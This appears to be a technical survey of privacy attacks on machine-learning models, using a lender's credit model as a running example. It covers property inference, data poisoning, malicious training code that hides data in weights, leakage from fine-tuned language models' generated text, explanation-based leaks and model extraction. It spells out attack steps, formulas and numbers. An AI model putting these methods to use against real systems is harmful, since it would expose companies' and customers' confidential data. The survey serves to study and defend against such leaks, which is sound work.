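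Improving a model can therefore increase or reduce the leak, depending on what causes it. Hartmann and colleagues tested each cause separately on artificial data, using both a parameter attack and a query attack. Better-fitted models were easier to attack when the property changed the correct answers, but worse-fitted models were easier to attack when it changed only the inputs. In the second case, raising the number of training records from 512 to 2,048 gave some protection. The researchers imitated a wrong model form by stopping the training early, so the evidence on that cause is indirect. On real data, Suri and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to leak more. Leakage was usually high after a single pass through the training data, and it fell once the model began to overfit, fitting quirks of its training records at the expense of new cases.

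### What makes the attack fail

The most obvious obstacle is candidate values that are close together. To average at least 75 percent accuracy, Suri and Evans's best attack needed a gap of at least 20 percentage points on the X-ray data and 50 to 60 points on the census data and photographs. The later KL attack does better, but it still has less information for telling close candidates apart. The true share may also match neither candidate. If 10 percent of the lender's customers were under 25, an attack that chooses between 30 and 50 percent would still return one of those values.

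The wrong type of shadow model can also ruin the attack. Suri and colleagues tried several combinations on the census data and averaged the accuracy over a range of shares. Against a small neural network, the attack averaged 82.5 percent with shadow models of the same type, 69.7 percent with random forests (collections of decision trees) and 56.6 percent with linear models. Adding a layer to the shadow networks made almost no difference. These results offer the lender little reassurance, because its own model is linear and the attack was right every time when both target and shadow models were linear.

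Less is known about how well attacks work when the attacker's auxiliary data are poor. Suri and colleagues say that nearly all attacks, including theirs, rely on the strong assumption that the attacker has data representative of the underlying population. The rival's customers might live in a region with higher wages, for example, and the shadow models would then differ from the lender's for reasons unrelated to age. In some experiments, the attacker's data are instead too similar to the target's. In a test on computer network graphs, Suri and Evans got near-perfect accuracy when both sets of data came from the same pool, but their best attack reached 63 percent when the data were separate.

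Finally, the property must affect the trained model. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) added a random yes-or-no attribute to each record, unrelated to anything else. The attack of Ganju and colleagues was right barely more than half the time, although an attacker who could also add records to the training data did far better. A property can affect the model without helping its predictions. Wavy hair has almost no correlation with an open mouth, and the KL attack could infer little about it from the model's answers, yet the attack on the parameters reached 92 percent. A test that uses only queries could therefore miss a leak that someone who steals the model could exploit.

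### Whether a fact about a group is worth protecting

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it reveals a general fact about a dataset, such as whether it included Google traffic, and hardly anything about a particular person. He makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. If a phone contributes its owner's health measurements, a property of that phone's data is a fact about the owner.

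The exception should be somewhat wider. A lender that trained a separate model for each dealer would face the same problem with a dealer who had sent it only three customers. Shares close to 0 or 100 percent are also a concern in datasets of any size. Domingo-Ferrer points out, in discussing membership inference, that if everyone in a training set has a disease, proving that someone is in the set reveals their diagnosis. Property inference could establish that everyone in the set has the disease. Similarly, if it showed that nearly all of the lender's customers had once defaulted on a loan, anyone known to have borrowed there would probably have defaulted too.

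Knowing a property of the training data as a whole can also improve attacks on individuals. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an inferred property to prepare an attribute inference attack on an image classifier, and the attack's accuracy rose from 50.0 to 89.4 percent. But that attack reads the model's internal activations, which the lender's dealers cannot see. For a membership inference attack that needed only queries, the gain was smaller, from 63.1 to 66.9 percent, and the attacker already held part of the training data. The evidence for a large gain therefore comes from an attacker with much better access than the rival has.

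The main reason to take the attack seriously is commercial and has little to do with individuals. Ateniese and colleagues worry that a competitor could learn what made a product's training data better than the competitor's, and they say explicitly that they are not interested in privacy leaks. Chase and colleagues give the example of a financial company that would share a fraud detector but not the volumes of its various transactions. Domingo-Ferrer's argument responds to European rules on personal data and is convincing for large and varied training sets. But it does not apply to the lender's age mix, which is valuable to a rival whether or not it reveals anything about a customer.

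### Proving a property to an auditor

The lender may want to reveal a property of its training data. A regulator might ask whether the lender trained its model on enough young borrowers to judge them fairly, and the lender might want to answer without handing over its customer files. Suri and colleagues mention a test by Juarez and colleagues that audits training data for shifts in the makeup of groups. The test compares a model's performance across groups and needs only labels.

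An audit requires more certainty than an attack. Suppose 10 of 100 lenders have too few young borrowers in their data, and the regulator's test is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds of lender. The test would correctly flag 9 of the 10, but would also wrongly flag 9 of the other 90. Half of the flagged lenders would be innocent, so the test could justify a closer look but not a fine.

In property attestation, the lender proves to the auditor that its training data have a required property, without showing the records. It could disclose its model type, training method and number of records so that the auditor can train closely matched shadow models. That should make the test more accurate, but it also lets the lender cheat by training many models on unsuitable data, running the test itself and submitting one that passes. Published accuracy figures do not account for such cheating,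 because nobody selected the models in those experiments to fool the test.

Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. The lender first publishes a short code that commits it to a particular set of records without revealing them. It then proves that at least 30 percent of the records belong to people under 25, and that training on the full set produced the deployed model. Proving only a minimum share would also keep the exact share from rivals. The second proof takes more computation because it has to cover every step of training. Neither proof would show that the ages in the records are true, so the auditor would still have to check a sample against other documents.

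## Property inference through added data, shared training and generated text

The attacks described so far can detect a property only if it already affects the target model. An attacker who adds records to the training data can create that effect. An attacker can also learn more by training a model jointly with the target's owner, or from a model that generates text resembling its training data.

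### Adding records to the training data

Suppose the lender's model now takes age as an input. The lender retrains it every year on 10,000 records, some of them from dealers who report which customers repaid. A rival that owns a dealership wants to know whether 30 or 50 percent of the lender's genuine customers are under 25. The rival reports 1,000 invented borrowers, all under 25 and all in default.

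If 30 percent of the 9,000 genuine customers are young, there are 2,700 of them, and the invented records make up 27 percent of all records of young borrowers. If half are young, there are 4,500, and the invented records make up 18 percent. The same invented records therefore distort the model more when there are fewer genuine young customers in its training data.

Chase and colleagues, who introduced this use of poisoning, give the size of the distortion. Let $p$ be the attacker's share of the training records and $t$ the hidden share of young people among the genuine ones. If a young applicant's chance of default is $q$ in the genuine data, in the poisoned data it is

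$$\tilde q = \frac{p}{p+t(1-p)} + \frac{t(1-p)}{p+t(1-p)}\,q$$

For an applicant with a 35 percent chance of default, $\tilde q$ is 53 percent if the hidden share is 30 percent, and 47 percent if it is 50 percent. A model that returns the more likely outcome will return "default" in the first case and "repay" in the second, so the rival needs only labels to tell the two cases apart.

With these numbers, the answer changes only for young applicants whose true chance of default is between about 31 and 39 percent. To find such cases, Chase and colleagues train several models on the attacker's own data and look for inputs that the models classify differently. They then train shadow models on data that includes the poisoned records, and train a linear classifier to distinguish the two shares by the shadow models' answers.

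Poisoning also removes the partial protection that Hartmann and colleagues found when the property was an input. After poisoning, the two versions of the data also differ in how often young applicants appear to default. If age is an input, the model can apply this false pattern specifically to young applicants, which helps the attacker.

The table shows results on census data, with training sets of 1,000 records. The attack on the parameters is one by Ganju and colleagues.

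| Property | Shares to distinguish | Attack on parameters, no poisoning | Label queries, no poisoning | Label queries with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attribute | 5% and 15% | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% of records poisoned) |
| Women | 40% and 60% | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% poisoned) |
| Black people | 10% and 25% | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% poisoned) |

Poisoning 3 percent of 1,000 records takes only 30 false records. For the random attribute, the poisoned records caused the entire leak. Chase and colleagues also attacked a spam filter trained on Enron emails, to learn whether 5 or 10 percent of the emails had a negative tone. The attack's accuracy passed 90 percent with about 10 percent poisoning, then fell as they added more, because too many false records obscure the genuine ones that the attacker wants to learn about.

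The formula assumes that the model learns the true probabilities in its training data, so a model that generalizes well should leak more. In the experiments, the attack's accuracy fell from 100 percent against a network with one hidden layer to 81 percent against one with five, both trained on 1,000 records. It rose to 92 percent when the five-layer network was trained on 10,000 records and the attacker used more shadow models.

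### Using scores to poison less

Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022), in *SNAP*, reduced the cost of the attack by using scores. A score can reveal a small shift long before the label changes. Their attacker takes records with the target property and the more common outcome, then reverses the outcome. For the lender, these would be young borrowers who repaid, reported as defaulters. If $\pi$ is the share of young customers who repay, their setup implies that poisoning raises each young applicant's odds of default by a fixed amount:

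$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{p}{\pi\,t\,(1-p)}$$

(The published formula has an extra term, because one step of the proof treats these applicants as certain to repay. The term is small for low-risk applicants.)

Suppose the rival supplies just 100 of the 10,000 records and 80 percent of young customers repay. For an applicant with a 5 percent chance of default, the model now predicts a default risk of 8.7 percent if the hidden share is 30 percent and 7.2 percent if it is 50 percent. The label is "repay" in both cases.

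SNAP converts the scores to log-odds, fits a bell curve to them for each candidate share and sets a cutoff between the two curves. It then queries the target model on many people with the property and chooses the share indicated by most of their scores. Each shadow model supplies hundreds of scores for fitting the curve, so four models per share are enough, whereas the earlier attack needed about 500.

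In a comparison on census data with 3 percent poisoning, SNAP distinguished training sets with 30 percent women from those with 50 percent with 91 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for the earlier attack. The gain in accuracy is hard to judge. The earlier attack's original paper reported 99 percent accuracy at the same poisoning rate, although for shares of 40 and 60 percent, and Chaudhari and colleagues had to rebuild the attack because its code was not public. The earlier attack also used only the model's predicted labels. When SNAP was limited to labels too, it reached 98 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the earlier attack, with 4.5 percent poisoning. The difference in speed is clearer, since SNAP took 13.6 seconds and the earlier attack took 768.

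Small groups are especially vulnerable to this attack. With eight added records, SNAP could detect with more than 95 percent accuracy whether the training data contained any members of a group that, when present, made up at most 0.2 percent of the data. Without these records, accuracy on the same tests was between 29 and 62 percent. A rival could use such a test to find out whether the lender has any customers in a particular trade.

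SNAP can also estimate a share without candidate values. It starts at 50 percent, compares shadow models with the target, and repeatedly halves the range of possible shares. For construction workers, who made up 3.0 percent of the data, the estimate was 32.6 percent without poisoning and 3.1 percent with 1 percent poisoning. For women, who made up 52.1 percent, the estimate rose from 30.3 percent without poisoning to 50.0 percent with 5 percent poisoning. But an estimate of 50 percent may only reflect the search's starting point. For private-sector workers, whose true share was 40 percent, SNAP returned exactly 50 percent at three of the four poisoning rates.

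A poisoning attacker has to choose the property before the lender trains the model and get the false records accepted. The lender might well notice 1,000 young defaulters from one dealer, but it would probably overlook eight. It would also get little warning from the model's performance. Chaudhari and colleagues found that poisoning lowered the F1 score, a standard measure of prediction quality, by at most 8 percent for large groups, and hardly at all at low poisoning rates.

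### Supplying the code or the starting model

Training code has access to the records, so an attacker who supplies it can have it count the customers under 25 and hide the result in the model. The attacker then doesn't need to infer anything from subtle shifts. For example, the code could train the model to answer seven absurd applications, known only to the attacker, with a chosen pattern of approvals and refusals. Seven yes-or-no answers allow 128 patterns, enough to encode any whole percentage. The attacker would need seven queries and no shadow models, and the lender's usual accuracy tests would be unlikely to include those applications.

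*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents GradLock, an attack that uses altered training code to store whole training records, rather than just a percentage, in a neural network's weights. The records could still be recovered after pruning and quantization, two common ways of compressing a model. The attack depends on the malicious code going unnoticed. In an accompanying user study, most participants did not detect or question such code, though the study was small and qualitative.

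Many companies adjust a model that someone else has trained to their own data, a practice called transfer learning. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023) shows that the supplier of the original model can prepare it for a later attack by training it to process inputs with the target property differently from other inputs. This difference carries over into the adjusted model and reveals whether the company's data included such inputs, for instance photographs of a particular person. The attack achieved an AUC above 0.9, which means that, given one model trained with such inputs and one trained without them, it would rank the first higher more than 90 percent of the time.

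### Training a model together

In each round of federated learning, every party trains the current model on its own records and sends only the model updates to a server, which combines them. A participant therefore sees the intermediate models as well as the finished one. Chase and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luca Melis and colleagues in which a participant used these updates to infer properties that held for a subgroup of the training data but not for the data as a whole. Chase and colleagues caution that the results are not directly comparable with their own, because the attacker in the 2019 study sees more than theirs does.

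A small calculation shows how directly an update can reveal a share. Suppose the lender and a dealer jointly train a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to predict repayment. All the weights start at zero, so at first the model gives everyone a 50 percent chance. If the dealer makes one standard training step on its own records, the model's constant changes by

$$\Delta b = \eta\,(\bar y - \bar p)$$

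Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar y$ is the share of the dealer's customers who repaid, and $\bar p$ is the average predicted chance of repayment, which is 50 percent. Both parties know the step size. If it is 0.1, a change of 0.03 means that exactly 80 percent repaid.

To infer the age mix, the lender also needs to know the repayment rate of young customers. If the model has an input that is 1 for people under 25 and 0 for everyone else, the weight on that input changes by $\eta\,t\,(r-0.5)$, where $t$ is the share of young customers and $r$ is their repayment rate. If the lender knows that 90 percent of young borrowers repay, a change of 0.012 implies that 30 percent of customers are under 25.

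In later rounds, the average prediction depends on the dealer's customers, so the lender would have to estimate it from auxiliary data. The relation also becomes less exact when a party takes many steps before sending its update. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) notes that attackers can recover labels and inputs from shared updates, particularly when the updates are fine-grained.

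The number of parties also affects what each can learn about the others. If the server publishes only the average of two equally weighted updates, each party can subtract its own and recover the other's. With 50 parties, the same subtraction gives only the average of the other 49 updates. The lender could then learn the combined age mix of the other parties' customers, but not the age mix of any one dealer's customers.

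### Language models

Suppose the lender also runs a chatbot. It built the chatbot by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, in this case past conversations with customers. If the chatbot writes new conversations that resemble the old ones, an attacker can count how many involve a young customer.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this idea on conversations between patients and doctors. They fine-tuned three openly available models, Llama 1, Pythia and Llama 3, in two ways. In question-answering mode, the model learns to predict only the doctor's reply, while in chat-completion mode it also learns to predict what the patient wrote. One task was to estimate the share of female patients when the true share was 30, 50 or 70 percent. Another was to estimate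 how many conversations concerned mental disorders, digestive disorders or childbirth.

Their simpler attack gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets it continue. Another language model, GPT-4o, then labels each generated text as having the property, lacking it or being unclear. For an opening $t$, let $S^*_t$ be the texts with a clear label, and let $\hat P(s)$ be 1 if text $s$ has the property and 0 if it does not. The estimate is

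$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{|S^*_t|}\sum_{s \in S^*_t}\hat P(s), \qquad \hat r = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\hat r_t$$

where $T$ is the set of openings. Suppose an attacker tries three openings on the lender's chatbot and generates ten texts from each.

| Opening | Under 25 | 25 or over | Unclear | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4/10 = 40% |
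| Third | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1/5 = 20% |

The final estimate is the average of the three, 32.5 percent. Pooling all the clear texts would give 8/23, or 34.8 percent, because the third opening would count for less. Dropping unclear texts can also bias the result. If young customers mention their age more often than older ones, the estimate will be too high.

The second attack uses shadow models and word frequencies. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five or six language models for each of seven shares of female patients, between 20 and 80 percent, and generated about 300,000 texts per model. For every word, they recorded the fraction of texts that contained it. They kept the words whose frequency was most closely related to the share of female patients, and trained a meta-classifier to estimate that share from the frequencies. The chosen words included "his" and "female" in chat-completion mode, and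 "ovaries" and "spotting" in question-answering mode, where word frequency was less closely related to the share of female patients.

The next table gives each attack's error for the share of female patients, in percentage points, averaged over the three true shares.

| Base model | Question answering: sampling | Question answering: word frequency | Chat completion: sampling | Chat completion: word frequency |
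|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Always guessing 50 percent would give an average error of 13.3 points. In question-answering mode, the sampling attack does worse than this baseline on all three models, and the word-frequency attack does barely better than it on Pythia. In chat-completion mode, both attacks work well, and sampling is more accurate and uses far fewer resources.

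More samples would not make the sampling attack accurate in question-answering mode. Huang and colleagues generated 6,000 texts per model, so if all were usable, chance alone would cause a typical error of only about 0.6 points. The errors arise because patients mostly reveal their sex in their own messages, which this kind of training does not teach the model to write. Its output instead reflects what it learned before fine-tuning. Llama 1 wrote about female patients 64 percent of the time before it saw the medical data. After fine-tuning, the errors were 36.5, 15.5 and 1.5 points for true female shares of 30, 50 and 70 percent, roughly what a fixed estimate near 65 percent would produce. Testing only the 70 percent case would make the attack look far more accurate than it is.

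The word-frequency attack does better in this mode because the shadow models share the target's tendencies, so the meta-classifier can correct for them. This correction requires knowing the base model. When Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 1 with shadow models built from Llama 3, the error for a true share of 30 percent rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, no better than guessing 50 percent. In chat-completion mode, the mismatch made little difference. The experiments also favor the attack because the shadow models' shares included the exact values to be found. The attacker's auxiliary data differed from the target's only in the share of female patients, and a rival could rarely obtain data that closely matched.

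For the medical topics, Huang and colleagues tested only the sampling attack. Patient and doctor both discuss a diagnosis, so the attack could work in either mode. Mental disorders were the subject of 5.1 percent of conversations, and the attack on Llama 3 misestimated that share by 1.4 percentage points in question-answering mode and 0.6 in chat-completion mode. The errors were largest for childbirth, the subject of 10.6 percent of conversations, at 7.7 and 4.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the base model less likely to write about childbirth.

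An estimate can also be accurate without any leakage from the fine-tuning data. On Pythia, the attack's error for mental disorders was 1.84 points before fine-tuning in question-answering mode and 1.82 points after it, so almost none of the accuracy came from the patients' data. A tester should therefore run the same prompts on the base model and count only the improvement as leakage.

The risk to the lender's chatbot depends largely on whether outsiders can make it write the customer's side of a conversation, because both attacks rely on the model continuing a message that the attacker has started. If the chatbot always replied as the lender's adviser, the attacker would see fewer signs of customers' ages, although the replies might still mention student loans or a first job.

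## What explanations reveal about the training data as a whole

The property inference attacks described so far use a model's parameters, answers, updates or generated text. Very little published work uses explanations for property inference, and the reviews by Allana and colleagues and Oksuz and colleagues include no attack that does. Recent experiments still concentrate on individuals. *Explanations Leak* (2026) names property inference as a threat to prediction services but studies membership inference. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) tests membership inference and the extraction of training records.

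There is at least one exception. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how a defense against one risk affects other risks, includes a small property inference experiment. Allana and colleagues may have missed it because their search excluded preprints and survey papers.

### The published experiment

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan trained neural networks on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The attacker had to tell whether women made up 50 percent of the training data or some other share. As usual, the attacker trained shadow models on both kinds of data, but the attack classifier learned from the shadow models' feature attributions instead of their scores.

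The experiment used three attribution methods. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two inputs. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity on the real input with its activity on a baseline input.

For most shares, the attack did better than random guessing. The table shows its accuracy at telling 50 percent women from 10 percent.

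| Network | Inputs | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,762 parameters | 42 | 48% | 49% | 53% |
| 44,162 parameters | 42 | 53% | 51% | 62% |
| 274,434 parameters | 42 | 63% | 68% | 70% |
| 733,314 parameters | 42 | 70% | 74% | 74% |
| Same hidden layers as the largest | 35 | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| Same hidden layers as the largest | 25 | 66% | 74% | 59% |
| Same hidden layers as the largest | 15 | 81% | 79% | 65% |

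Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conclude that larger networks leak more and that additional inputs reduce the leak. The results support the first conclusion, and better predictions do not explain the difference in leakage, because all four networks with 42 inputs predicted income about equally well. The second conclusion is less secure because the attack's accuracy falls as the number of inputs rises from 15 to 35, but is higher again for every method with all 42.

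The experiment tested whether explanations leak a property at all and did not measure marginal leakage. The researchers say they did not test whether explanations improve the best existing attacks. The KL attack by Suri and colleagues, which uses only predictions and substantially outperformed earlier attacks, would be a strong baseline for such a test. The accuracies in the table also appear to be for single explanations, and an attacker could combine hundreds from the same model.

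### Calculating an average from SHAP values

Some explanations reveal a property of the training data through simple algebra, without shadow models. The calculations below follow from the definitions of the explanation methods, and none of the studies above tested them as attacks.

Suppose the lender's model is still a weighted sum, but its scores now run from 0 to 1 and it has an extra input that is 1 for applicants under 25 and 0 for everyone else. If the SHAP software treats the inputs as independent, the SHAP value of this input is

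$$\phi = w\,(x - m)$$

where $w$ is the input's weight, $x$ is the applicant's value and $m$ is the average value in the background data. Since the input is always 0 or 1, $m$ is the share of background customers under 25. A young applicant receives a SHAP value of −0.28 for this input, and an older applicant receives +0.12:

$$w(1-m) = -0.28, \qquad w(0-m) = 0.12$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $w = -0.40$. The second equation then gives $m = 0.12/0.40 = 0.30$, so 30 percent of the background customers are under 25.

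The applicants' other inputs do not matter and the attacker needs no scores, so two explanation letters that applicants posted online would be enough. Rounding limits the precision of the estimate. With two decimal places, the true share could be anywhere from about 29 to 31 percent. With one decimal place, the letters would show −0.3 and +0.1, and the share could be anywhere from 12.5 to 37.5 percent.

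For other inputs, the same equation gives an average. The refused applicant in the earlier example had an income of $45,000, entered as 45. Income had a weight of 0.8 and a SHAP value of −8, so the average income in the background data is 45 + 8/0.8 = 55, or $55,000. The same calculation gives an average debt burden of 25 percent and an average of six years in the job. Other attribution methods can leak averages too. For a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients also equals $w(x-m)$ if its baseline is the average input. Duddu and Boutet (2022) used such a baseline in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, although they were inferring facts about individuals.

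This leak differs in kind from leaks through predictions. Two lenders with the same scoring formula but different customers would give an applicant the same score but different SHAP values. An attacker who sees only the scores can recover the formula's weights, but has to infer the customers' ages from whatever slight effect those ages had on the weights during training.

### When the SHAP calculation fails

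The calculation recovers the average of the background data, which may not be the training data. If the lender uses 100 randomly chosen training records, the share under 25 in that sample will typically differ from the share in the full training data by about 4.6 percentage points. If it uses a public dataset, the result doesn't describe the lender's customers. Some software compares each applicant with a single reference record, as in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), and $m$ would then be 0 or 1.

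The equation also assumes that the effect of being under 25 is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that being under 25 lowers the score by 0.20 for applicants with a steady job and by 0.60 for those who recently changed jobs. In the background data, 30 percent of customers are under 25. Recent job changers make up 40 percent of all customers and two-thirds of the young ones. The attacker's estimate then depends on which two applicants they compare:

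| Young applicant | Older applicant | Estimated share under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | Steady job | 36% |
| Changed jobs | Changed jobs | 33% |
| Changed jobs | Steady job | 24% |
| Steady job | Changed jobs | 47% |

Comparing applicants who differ only in age keeps the error small in this example, but a model with many such interactions could produce larger errors. The attacker can detect the problem by changing the other inputs and querying the model again. The SHAP value for age would stay the same in a weighted sum, so if it changes, the simple equation does not hold.

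### Using the base value when age is not an input

If the model does not use age, there is no SHAP value for it. The base value can still reveal the age mix, because it is the average score of the background customers. Let $t$ be the share of them under 25, $s_1$ the average score of the young ones and $s_0$ the average score of the others. The base value is

$$b = t\,s_1 + (1-t)\,s_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{s_0 - b}{s_0 - s_1}$$

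The rival queries the model with records of its own borrowers, whose ages it knows, and finds that the young ones score 0.30 on average and the others 0.60. If the base value is 0.51, then $t$ = (0.60 − 0.51)/(0.60 − 0.30) = 0.09/0.30, which is again 30 percent.

This calculation works for any model, not just a weighted sum, provided that the base value is an average of scores and the rival averages its own results on the same scale. For example, some software reports SHAP values in log-odds, in which case the rival would have to average log-odds too.

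The weak point is the rival's estimate of the two group averages. If the rival's young borrowers earn more than the lender's, they might score 0.36 on average instead of 0.30, and the estimated share would rise to 38 percent. Errors in the averages also matter more when the groups have similar scores. Overestimating both averages by 0.01 adds about 3 percentage points to the estimated share when the averages are 0.30 apart, but 33 points when they are 0.03 apart. If the averages are equal, the base value contains no information about the age mix.

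### Bin edges and plots

LIME's default bin edges are quartiles of the background data, so the refused applicant's explanation shows that a quarter of the background customers earn less than $38,000 and half earn less than $52,000.

A rival can use such an edge to estimate the age mix of the lender's customers. Suppose that half of those customers earn less than $52,000, as do 71 percent of the rival's young borrowers and 41 percent of its older ones. If the lender's customers are similar to the rival's within each age group, the share under 25 must be (50 − 41)/(71 − 41), or 30 percent. The edges for debt and time in the job give further estimates, and if these disagree, the rival's borrowers probably differ from the lender's. Magara and colleagues found that an attacker extracting a model can replace the lender's edges with its own and lose little, but property inference uses the difference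 between the two sets of edges.

Plots that describe a whole model can reveal more. Müssener and colleagues examined several types that draw on the training data. An accumulated local effects plot divides each input's range into intervals that hold equal shares of the training records. If age is split into 20 intervals and the sixth ends at 24, about 30 percent of the customers are 24 or younger. A SHAP dependence plot has one point for each record, so a reader can count the young customers unless the points overlap.

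An individual conditional expectation plot has one line for each customer, showing how that customer's score would change if one input changed. An attacker who has a plot for every input and can tell which lines belong to the same customer can look for a score that all of that customer's lines share. This is normally the customer's real score, and the input values at which the lines reach it are the customer's real inputs. In tests by Müssener and colleagues, this method recovered a large share of the training records from neural networks, few from random forests and none from decision trees. It fails when the same score appears more than once on a line, which is common for trees because they return few distinct scores.

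### Counterfactuals that are real customers

Müssener and colleagues also tested DiCE, a tool for generating counterfactuals, using a setting that makes it select them from the training data. An attacker who submits invented applicants therefore receives real records. The attack succeeded on every dataset and model type the researchers tried.

The real records an attacker collects are not a random sample of the training data, so their age mix can be misleading. Müssener and colleagues found that some records were never returned because they were too far from any record with the opposite prediction. Suppose that 3,000 of the lender's 10,000 customers are under 25 and that young customers tend to be closer to the cutoff. If half of the young customers and a quarter of the others can ever appear as counterfactuals, the attacker could collect 1,500 young customers and 1,750 older ones. The apparent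 share under 25 would be 46 percent instead of 30. To correct for this, the attacker could run the same tool on shadow models and measure how much its samples differ from their training data.

### Record counts in published trees

A lender might publish a small decision tree to show how it makes lending decisions. Trees trained with scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, include the number of training records with each label at every branching point and endpoint. If the first question is whether the applicant is under 25, the counts give the exact share of customers under 25 in the training data and how many of them repaid.

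*Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) uses such counts to reconstruct as much of the training data as possible. Each record must satisfy every condition on the path to its endpoint, so the attacker can rule out any combination of inputs that does not. Rule lists, which apply if-then rules in order, reveal more, because a record that reached the third rule cannot have matched the first two.

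To measure the result, Ferry and colleagues compare the uncertainty that remains with the uncertainty of someone who has not seen the tree. For a tree whose endpoint $j$ holds $C_j$ of the $n$ records and allows $N_j$ combinations of inputs,

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \frac{\sum_j C_j \log_2 N_j}{n \log_2 N}$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations without the tree. A value of 1 means that the attacker has learned nothing, and 0 means a perfect reconstruction.

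Suppose the lender sorts income into eight bands, debt into four and time in the job into four, which makes 128 combinations. It publishes a tree with three endpoints. The fourth column of the table shows how many of the rival's borrowers in each group are young.

| Endpoint | Lender's customers | Possible combinations | Rival's borrowers under 25 | Implied young customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
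| Lower income, higher debt | 3,000 | 32 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Lower income, lower debt | 2,000 | 32 | 45% | 900 |
| Higher income | 5,000 | 64 | 12% | 600 |

The remaining uncertainty is (3,000 × 5 + 2,000 × 5 + 5,000 × 6)/(10,000 × 7), or 79 percent, so the tree reveals little about any one customer. But it implies that exactly 3,000 customers, or 30 percent, are young, even though it does not mention age. A tree can therefore score well on a measure of how hard records are to reconstruct and still expose a property of the whole dataset.

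Ferry and colleagues compared decision trees and rule lists built by greedy algorithms, which choose each step without looking ahead, with ones built by algorithms that search for the best overall model. Their main experimental finding was that, at the same accuracy, the optimal models were often smaller and leaked less about their training data. This result concerns reconstruction of records, and they did not test property inference although, according to Allana and colleagues, they saw the potential for it.

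The counts describe only the records used to build the tree. If the lender built the tree from invented applicants' records to imitate its real model, the counts would not describe its customers.

### An experiment to measure the gain

To find out what SHAP values add to property inference, a tester could train stand-ins for the lender's model, half on data in which 30 percent of borrowers are young and half on data in which 50 percent are. The tester would then attack each one under three conditions.

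| The attacker receives | Background data |
|---|---|
| Scores only | None |
| Scores, SHAP values and base value | 100 records from that stand-in's own training data |
| Scores, SHAP values and base value | The same 100 public records for every stand-in |

The difference in accuracy between the first two conditions is the marginal leakage. If the gain disappears in the third condition, where all the stand-ins share the same background data, the leak came from the lender's choice of reference records, not its model. If some gain remains, the SHAP values are probably reducing the number of queries the attacker needs, because an attacker who has the public records could compute the same values from enough scores.

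The tester should keep the request budget and auxiliary data fixed. The scores-only baseline should be the better of the KL attack and a meta-classifier with the same design as the one that receives SHAP values. Each stand-in should count as one guess, no matter how many explanations the attacker collects from it. The tester should also repeat the experiment with and without age as an input, and with both a weighted sum and a neural network, because the two calculations fail under different conditions.

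For a model that is a weighted sum of inputs including age, much of the result follows from theory. SHAP values reveal the share of young people among the 100 background records, up to rounding. That share should distinguish training data with 30 percent young people from training data with 50 percent about 98 percent of the time, but 30 percent from 32 percent only about 59 percent of the time. By Suri and Evans's measure of leaked records, the estimate leaks as much as 100 records would, so a larger background sample would leak more.

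## Extracting a model from its predictions alone

The number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model from its predictions alone depends on the type of model and on what the service returns. Three queries can reveal every weight of a two-input scoring formula, while copying a small neural network exactly can take billions. These query counts are the baseline for judging what an explanation adds.

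### Solving for the weights

Suppose the lender uses a logistic regression with two inputs, income $a$ and debt $b$, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the service returns the confidence $p$. The attacker can calculate the weighted sum $s$ behind it:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The value $s$ is the log-odds. Here are the results of three queries.

| Income $a$ | Debt $b$ | Confidence | Log-odds |
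|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 |

With both inputs at zero, the log-odds equal the model's constant, so the constant is −1. Raising income from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, and raising debt from 0 to 1 subtracts 1. The lender's formula is therefore $s = 2a - b - 1$. The attacker can check it by querying the model with both inputs at 1, where the formula predicts a confidence of 0.5.

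Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method against logistic regressions trained on public datasets. A model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights and a constant, so $d+1$ queries are enough, whatever the size of the training set, provided that no query repeats information from the others. The attack took 41 queries on average, and every copy agreed with its target on all the inputs tested. At Google's prices at the time, a copy would have cost less than 10 cents.

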